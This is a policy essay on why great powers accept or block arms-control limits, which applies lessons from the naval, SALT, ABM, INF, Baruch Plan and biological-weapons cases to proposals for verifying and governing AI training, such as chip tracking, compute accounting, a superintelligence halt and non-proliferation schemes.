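A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft that way. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also saw inspections as a useful way to show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

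In the dead zone, inspectors would have to look closely to verify a limit, and doing so would reveal too much sensitive information. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose sensitive information about American forces.

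Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain their failure to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the détente of the 1970s, and in June 1979 the two governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles. They also agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987, while their third attempt at a deal on anti-satellite weapons was failing.

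The wider pattern rests on few cases. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and only two have the most favourable combination of features. Biotechnology is in the dead zone but is still covered by a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, although the treaty has no effective means of checking compliance.

### Four treaties and how they ended

The best-known arms agreements between great powers are a further test. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the SALT I agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed 15 years later.

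| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size, guns and total tonnage of large warships | Spies and newspapers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defence sites, interceptors and radars | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
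| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, inspectors and a scanner | The United States withdrew in 2019 |

Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so foreign governments had time to notice a violation. The British Admiralty thought it could count ships and guns without inspections. Spies could not detect a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought such a small excess hardly mattered. As the theory predicts, the naval powers limited what they could monitor from outside but failed to limit aircraft and armies, which they could not monitor that way.

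The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept the inspections either. In 1972 the two governments agreed to SALT I without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. The problem then was that the same rockets and launch pads served both the space programme and the armed forces. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on open pads. Better satellites and the separation of military missiles from space rockets both made a deal easier, and one case can't show which mattered more.

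SALT I counted silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could see those more reliably than the missiles themselves. Each side could still put several warheads on one missile, so its firepower grew while its launcher count stayed within the limit. A cap on training compute could have the same weakness if algorithms kept improving, because developers could train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

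Satellites also worked well for verifying the ABM Treaty. In 1983 they revealed a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states such as North Korea.

The INF Treaty is the best example of how a better verification method can make a deal possible. The missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape detection by satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors move freely around American weapons factories either. One difficulty was that a Soviet plant that had made the banned SS-20 also made the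 SS-25, which the treaty would still allow. The two missiles had almost identical first stages. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory exit that measured each missile's second stage, which was enough to identify an SS-20 without revealing the details of an SS-25.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation. Both governments now thought they could safely allow enough inspection to catch serious cheating. They still limited the risk by ending the inspections after a fixed period. The treaty itself lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, an accusation Russia denied.

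The trade-off therefore better explains how these agreements began than how they ended. Japan left the naval treaty because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet radar, while the INF Treaty collapsed even though the suspected Russian missile was detected. A state that has accepted inspection can also reject it later. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

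### AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. An armed force and a delivery company could use almost the same model, with the differences in its inner workings. An inspector who examined those might also learn how other weapons work or discover valuable commercial secrets. This problem is likely to grow as AI spreads through both the armed forces and the economy.

The argument applies best to agreements that allow civilian AI and limit military AI. A cap on the compute used for any training run avoids part of the problem, because inspectors would only need to know how large the run was. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies much easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but that would have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A cap on training would do much less harm, since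 it would leave existing models and smaller training runs alone. Governments would still give up whatever larger models might have done for medicine or industry. They would also have to let inspectors into data centres that may handle military work.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest trying to keep military AI recognisable rather than controlling AI itself. A group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, would set standards for AI in weapons. The standards might require this AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, or explain its decisions in a way people can follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

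Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the cartel for commercial reasons. Governments are major customers, and a company that stayed out could lose their business. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel would not restrict how capable AI becomes. Its purpose is to stop rivals from hiding weapons among civilian products, so that they can still negotiate limits later. Vaynman and Volpe say that it could work only if:

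- being first to AGI did not let a state eliminate its rivals;
- a state gained little by disguising military AI as civilian;
- the rules did not expose companies' secrets.

People who want limits on AI because they fear a race to AGI often reject the first condition. Anyone determined to cheat could leave out the watermark and use an ordinary civilian model. The cartel would have little control over open-weight models, which armed forces could adapt without asking a supplier. The United States and China would also have to agree on common standards while each tries to depend less on the other's technology.

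Another approach, from Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article, is to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A ban on attacking power grids with AI, for instance, would need no inspectors in data centres. But other states could respond only after an attack had done damage.

### Checking a limit on AI training

Researchers have proposed many ways to check whether countries are obeying a limit on AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing more in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, considers many of the same methods and assumes that a well-funded government is trying to evade them.

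| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness | Effect of cheaper training or hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared sites | How many chips a country has, and where | Needs an early start, because many chips are already in use | Small unregistered stocks become dangerous |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared or missing chips at a known site | Layout and security, and possibly trade secrets | Could start at once if governments allowed it | Inspectors must visit more sites, and can't visit hidden ones |
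| Reporting by the chips | A chip's location, and perhaps what it is running | Rough location, and possibly models and code | Needs more secure chips | Misses older or altered chips |
| Satellites | Large buildings, power supplies and cooling | Little that rivals can't already see | In use | Miss small or well-hidden sites |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | The accuser's sources, if it has to show evidence | In use | Smaller projects leave fewer traces |
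| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Whatever the informant knows | Could start soon | Smaller projects employ fewer potential informants |

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory and use cameras to check that they stayed in their declared data centres. This would miss some chips that have already been smuggled, so MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add monitoring of the black market.

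Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are being used for. One approach is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can work for 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and the operator can prove what they did for 95 per cent of that time. About 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained. If a banned training run needs 5 million, the operator can't have carried one out there. But if better algorithms reduce that to 1 million, the unexplained time is enough for a banned run, and equally complete records would no longer prove compliance.

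Inspectors could check the operator's account by measuring how much power the chips use and repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both governments trust. They could also attach devices that record the data passing between chips. Both governments would examine these devices first, and technicians could add some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole group of machines and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The method provides evidence about known data centres but not about hidden ones.

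Scher and Thiergart also recommend a simpler measure, restricting how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips. A model answering questions sends out only text, at a few kilobytes per page. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more, about 200 gigabytes for one full set of updates to a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. Chips with a slow connection could therefore still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The measure would be less effective if developers learned to train models with much less communication, and Scher and Thiergart regard progress in training across many sites as one of the main difficulties for verification.

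Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could put it in another computer near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded state.

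Governments may distrust the monitoring equipment too. Chinese officials already worry that American chips could arrive with hidden flaws, and they would have more reason to worry about chips that report to foreign inspectors. American officials would have the same concern about Chinese equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest technologies that reveal whether a developer has followed a rule without giving inspectors its models, data or code. These would serve the same purpose for AI as the scanner did for the INF Treaty. If engineers can build a version that both governments trust, AI may fall outside the dead zone.

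Even a perfectly discreet device would leave some risk, because inspectors would have to know the data centre's location to install it, and an attacker could use that information.

Whistleblowers are the cheapest option, but governments can't know in advance how well they will work. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 99 per cent. If fear or loyalty lowers each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 39 per cent. If each person's chance stays at 1 per cent but only 20 people know, it is 18 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the others. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but the success of this depends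 on how well people can lie.

Baker and colleagues expect governments to combine verification methods, and they describe six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data, sensors with repeated calculations, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images would supplement these. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would have a 98 per cent chance. However, a secret data centre could defeat several layers at once, because inspectors can't attach devices to chips they don't know about. If only the last three layers still worked, the chance would fall to 88 per cent, and it would be lower if each layer had less than a 50 per cent chance.

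Hidden compute is likely to become the most serious gap in enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that as violations require less compute, detecting hidden capacity becomes impractical before other parts of enforcement do. Current methods can find a large data centre but may not find one the size of a single rack. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal an underwater site, and describes the feasibility of training frontier models there as unclear. A violator may not need to build under water if a few thousand chips in ordinary buildings are enough.

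Much of the equipment is also not ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although they thought engineers could design and test one promising device in under two years. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade monitoring on or attached to chips until the technology improves substantially. In the meantime, physical access can replace some of the missing technology, but it exposes more, so rivals are less likely to grant it. Better devices would ease that problem, but by the time they are ready, a dangerous model might need so little compute that inspectors could no longer find everyone able to train one.

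## Which AI governance proposals would great powers block?

A great power may refuse a limit even if its rivals can check it, as Japan did when it left the naval treaty in the 1930s. Five questions, drawn from cases like this one, help to predict how a great power will respond to a proposal:

1. Does it freeze someone's disadvantage? A state that is behind will resist a rule that keeps it there, and a state that is ahead will resist one that cancels its lead.
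2. How much does cheating pay? The more a secret violation could bring, the less each side can trust the other's promise.
3. What does inspection expose? The more inspectors would learn, the worse the transparency-security trade-off.
4. Who could punish a great power that broke the rules? If nobody could, the rule depends on each side's continuing to want it.
5. Does it remove a veto? Great powers are used to being able to stop decisions that affect their security.

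A single bad answer can be enough to make a proposal fail, so adding up the answers to get a score is pointless.

### The Baruch Plan

Great powers have seriously discussed international ownership of a strategic technology once before. In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to decide how to control them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American proposals. A State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the authority collapsed.

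Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, toughened this plan and presented it on 14 June 1946. The text of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), argues that if only the authority may lawfully do dangerous work, inspectors who find anyone else doing it need not ask what it is for. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan five days later.

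| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | They stay in national hands |
| Punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country applies its own laws |
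| Security Council veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States still had its bombs, and the United States could then have abandoned the plan having lost very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

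Baruch's plan would also have kept the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had made a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how to make one if the system broke down.

The two sides argued most about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, regardless of the Security Council's voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

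By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of a deal on atomic energy and kept talking for propaganda. The Soviet Union was doing much the same. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

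Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because several other problems were each enough to make it fail. They also warn against reading too much into one case. Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and no AI disaster has shown everyone the danger as Hiroshima did. A state that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from building more, but there is no known point at which more AI capability stops being useful. A state that accepted second place in AI might therefore keep falling further behind as the technology improved.

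### What Washington and Beijing want now

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported that he did not name a specific rule he would block. The next day, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported that both presidents wanted to cooperate on safety rules and had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Trump seems to object more to rules made by international bodies than to deals he negotiates himself.

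China's stated position is almost the reverse. At the summit, President Xi and other Asian leaders called for AI to be fairly shared and regulated (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). In July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. It stands outside the UN system, and its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

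China has given up little so far by supporting global governance. The new organisation is supposed to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of these aims would stop a Chinese company from training a larger model, so Beijing's speeches are weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit. Trump's speeches are fairly good evidence that Washington would currently refuse a binding limit made by a global body.

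Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that both governments have deeper reasons to refuse. The United States needs little from other countries on AI, because it could regulate its own developers through domestic law. Verification would also be politically difficult for both powers, because they would have to let outsiders near confidential models and training methods, and China would have to accept scrutiny of smuggled chips. Researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but governments that distrust each other still find it unacceptable. Leicht adds that Washington would be suspicious of any country that joined a Chinese-led process.

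Leicht expects only narrow agreements, and only after something has gone wrong. The naval treaty of 1922 came four years after the First World War, when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. This suggests that many refusals are temporary, so a useful forecast should include what would end them. The table applies the five questions to the main proposals for governing AI.

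| Proposal | Whose disadvantage does it freeze? | What could a cheat gain? | What does inspection expose? | Who could punish a great power? | Does it remove a veto? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt on superintelligence | China's, in part, but the United States also loses its lead | Possibly dominance | Data centres and some research | Only the other great power | No | Blocked unless both fear superintelligence more than each other |
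| One joint project with a monopoly | Little among members | Possibly dominance | The project's own models and methods | Only the other great power | Depends on its voting rules | Blocked unless neither thinks it could win alone |
| An agency that inspects everyone | None, unless it also sets limits | Depends on the limits | Data centres, including military ones | Only the other great power | No, if it reports to the Security Council | Blocked unless inspection exposes much less |
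| A ban on spreading advanced AI | That of every country without it | A great deal for a country without it | Mainly other countries' data centres | Nobody | No | Feasible in a narrow form |
| A UN body that decides by majority | Depends on the majority | Depends on its rules | Whatever the majority chooses | Nobody | Yes | Blocked now |
| Control by one state | Everyone else's, perhaps for good | No agreement to break | Everyone else's programmes | Nobody | Yes, in practice | Needs no consent, but rivals would resist |

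### A halt on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the limit.

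Under the draft, any group of more than 16 H100s (advanced Nvidia chips), or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored building. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the banned training scale, while a hidden group of 1,000 would need just over three weeks. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken the limit. If algorithms made training three times as efficient every year, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months.

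MIRI's draft agreement addresses the rivalry between the United States and China by putting both countries in charge. They would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and each could do its own checking. Neither could be outvoted while the council had only two members, so the draft avoids the fight over the veto that Baruch started. The two countries would then bring in all the others, using sanctions if necessary. MIRI estimates that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by only the United States and China might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

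The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. American officials would have to explain why they had stopped while ahead. China also has grounds to object, because existing models would stay in use and the best of them are American. The greater difficulty is that a country might gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and no court or council could force a great power to stop. The draft allows members to disrupt a dangerous project, but doing so against the United States or China would mean sabotage or war.

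In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The INF Treaty is consistent with this, because both superpowers kept many other missiles that could reach the same targets. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, so this history gives little reason to expect great powers to accept limits on developing it.

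The two governments would therefore block a halt unless both came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape control no matter who built it. Each would then have much less to gain from cheating, because it would endanger itself too, and it would matter less that no one can punish a great power. Each government would also need to know that the other shared this belief, or it might race anyway.

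MIRI acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such a treaty and proposes building up to it in stages. These stages could bring back the problem of 1946. If the first step were to register every chip, for instance, each side would reveal where its data centres were before the other had given up anything. Registering a few sites at a time, in both countries at once, would reduce this risk.

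### One project for the whole world

Rival governments could develop advanced AI together instead of trying to stop the race. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for two very different ideas. One is a shared laboratory that works alongside national and commercial ones. The other is a monopoly, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

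MAGIC is meant to prevent a race by allowing only one project. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits, although states give up more of their sovereignty. Baruch made the same argument about inspection, but it is weaker for AI. Under his plan, a uranium plant that didn't belong to the international authority would have been suspicious in itself. With AI, inspectors would still have to find out whether a large data centre was being used to train a banned model or just to answer customers' questions.

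A joint project would also bring rivals' scientists together to build the technology that each country most wants to keep from the other. If it fell apart after five years, each government would have staff who knew the project's methods, and whichever had the main data centre on its territory could seize the models. The planners of 1946 hoped to manage this danger by spreading nuclear plants across countries. Baruch said that a state that seized one might need up to 12 months to make a bomb, which would give the others some time to react. They would have much less time with AI, because a government could copy a trained model in hours.

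Even if the project held together, its members would have to agree on what the AI should do and who could give it orders before they finished building it. A halt would postpone that decision. A joint project would also require the American government to shut down or take over the most advanced work of some of the country's most valuable companies.

The two governments would block a monopoly on advanced AI unless both concluded that neither could safely win alone. Even then, they would probably find a halt easier to agree on because, unlike a monopoly, it would not require them to share their best technology.

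A version of CERN for AI safety research is feasible. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so its members don't give each other a military advantage by taking part. A safety laboratory could work the same way if it avoided research that also made models more capable. Taxpayers in the member countries would pay for it, and no company would have to stop anything, which makes the laboratory easier to agree on but also means it would do little to slow a race.

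### Inspectors for everyone

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect any project above a certain size. The comparison is attractive because the IAEA exists and has the backing of great powers, which support it partly because it hardly inspects them.

The agency began work in 1957, five years after the UN wound up the commission that had debated Baruch's plan. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the agency as a much weaker body than the one Baruch had proposed, and suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. The agency's inspections became much more important under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which treats states unequally. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States,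 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material.

The five nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into only the civilian plants they choose. In 1967, the United States offered to open its plants, except those important to national security, because West Germany and other industrial countries complained that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. If the IAEA finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report the case to the Security Council, where any of the five can veto a punishment.

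Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out elsewhere, and expect more resistance where AI overlaps with hacking, because cyber weapons depend on secrecy. Listing a state's cyber weapons would compromise them, whereas artillery shells are just as dangerous after inspectors count them.

An AI agency that gave the United States and China the same exemptions would be feasible but would do almost nothing to limit a race between them. Inspectors would visit data centres in Brazil or India but miss almost all the largest training runs, so smaller countries would bear the burden of inspection despite posing less of the danger. The American and Chinese governments would block an agency with real access to their data centres unless engineers could build discreet monitoring devices that both governments trusted.

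### Rules for other countries first

Great powers could also accept the inequality openly and agree to keep dangerous AI from spreading to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this "NPT+", a non-proliferation regime that states enforce themselves, with clear norms about how they may use the technology. They regard it as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for governing powerful military technologies. They think it may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, though perhaps a less effective one than it was for nuclear weapons.

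Rivalry is less of an obstacle to this proposal because the rivals need to agree only on what third parties may have. The United States, China and Russia did this in 2015, when they joined European governments in a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme but not their own. The United States abandoned the deal three years later, which shows that such cooperation can be fragile.

For a great power, NPT+ does well on most of the five questions. It keeps other countries at a disadvantage, its inspectors work mostly in those countries, and nobody loses a veto. But two features of the AI rivalry are obstacles to it.

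One obstacle is that Washington treats China as a country that must not get advanced AI, while a regime of this kind would require the United States to recognise China as a legitimate holder. American governments have made a similar change before. In 1964 American officials were still discussing whether to attack China's nuclear programme, and four years later the NPT included China among the states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons.

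The other obstacle is that Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. A ban on spreading advanced AI would require Beijing to restrain these companies and to withhold technology from the developing countries it says it represents. Xi called Beijing's new organisation an answer to the Global South at its launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), so an openly unequal treaty would embarrass him.

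A narrow version is therefore more likely than a general one. The two governments could agree to withhold only models that would help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids. Both would gain from this, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear such attacks, though it would still have to accept some limits on what its companies publish.

Countries without advanced AI would lose the most. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons received promises of help with peaceful nuclear energy and of good-faith disarmament negotiations by the nuclear powers. Most countries could manage without nuclear power, but AI has uses across the economy, so a country that could not build its own would depend on American or Chinese suppliers for much more. The wider the ban, the more compensation those countries would probably demand, and the more reason they would have to build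 AI in secret. Researchers and small companies that rely on open models would also lose out.

### Majority rule at the United Nations

At the same event in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". A body that decided by majority vote would take this idea furthest. Supporters of such a body argue that two rival countries should not be able to hold up rules that protect everyone, and that rules with wide support are harder to defy.

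If UN members could set binding AI rules by majority vote, the United States and China would have two votes out of 193. Neither could know in advance what the majority would decide about its developers, its armed forces or the sharing of its technology. Either could prevent the UN from acquiring this power, because an amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it. Other countries could set up a body by separate treaty, but it would bind only those that joined.

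The Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a press report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never took effect.

Great powers would now block any body that could bind them by majority vote, and it is hard to think of a realistic condition that would change this. Trump's attack on "globalist" rules was aimed at this kind of arrangement. China is friendlier to the UN, but it has given no sign that it would surrender its veto. An advisory body is much more acceptable because any government can ignore its advice.

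### Control by one state

One country could also try to govern AI by getting so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* examines an American version, in which a national project develops advanced AI and establishes unilateral control over it worldwide. This version is based on scenarios by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The approach is attractive because the winner would need no treaty, and a single government could impose safeguards on its own project and keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

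The same paper rates the project's risks of war, loss of control of the AI, and lasting tyranny as high. The American government would have to keep its lead, turn it into a decisive advantage, avoid a war, and solve the technical problem of control under time pressure. Failure at any of these could be disastrous.

Rivals have strong reasons to resist a proposal that would let whoever first builds transformative AI fix their disadvantage, perhaps permanently, and inspect them without being inspected. Nobody could punish the winner if it later abused its position. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme by force. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to assume that the winner would show the same restraint, and a Chinese leader would be unlikely to rely on it.

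The nuclear monopoly was also short. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came about a year after the four-year mark and still surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so an American attempt at control would require either a sudden leap in capability or a way to hold China back for years. China would have time to respond to a slow attempt, and signs of a fast one could give it a reason to attack.

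## Which agreements survive on paper but are weakened by rivalry?

A great power that dislikes an agreement can weaken it without blocking it. It can join and cheat, stall the talks, exempt its armed forces, stay away while others sign, or loosen its own rules for fear of falling behind.

### Secret violation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that Russia now holds.

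The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its germ-weapons programme at about the same time. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and did some civilian work. Its scientists secretly turned plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the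 programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for 17 years.

Rivalry was at least part of the cause. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this. Soviet leaders may also have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

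Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies.

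A government could hide a banned AI project in the same way, inside a data centre that also does ordinary commercial work. The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but none of them revealed how large it was until 14 years after the treaty entered into force.

### A veto for every member

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Experts met three times between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a standing group of government experts has met every year since.

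Consensus is hard to reach among 128 members. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that nobody objected. In practice, a few military powers raise most of the objections, and their chance of objecting is much higher than 1 per cent.

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) records provisional agreement on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, though no part of the text would be final until all of it was. The GGE adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. On the same day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted international rules would be possible given American and Russian opposition.

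The doubts proved justified in November, at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the week:

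| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
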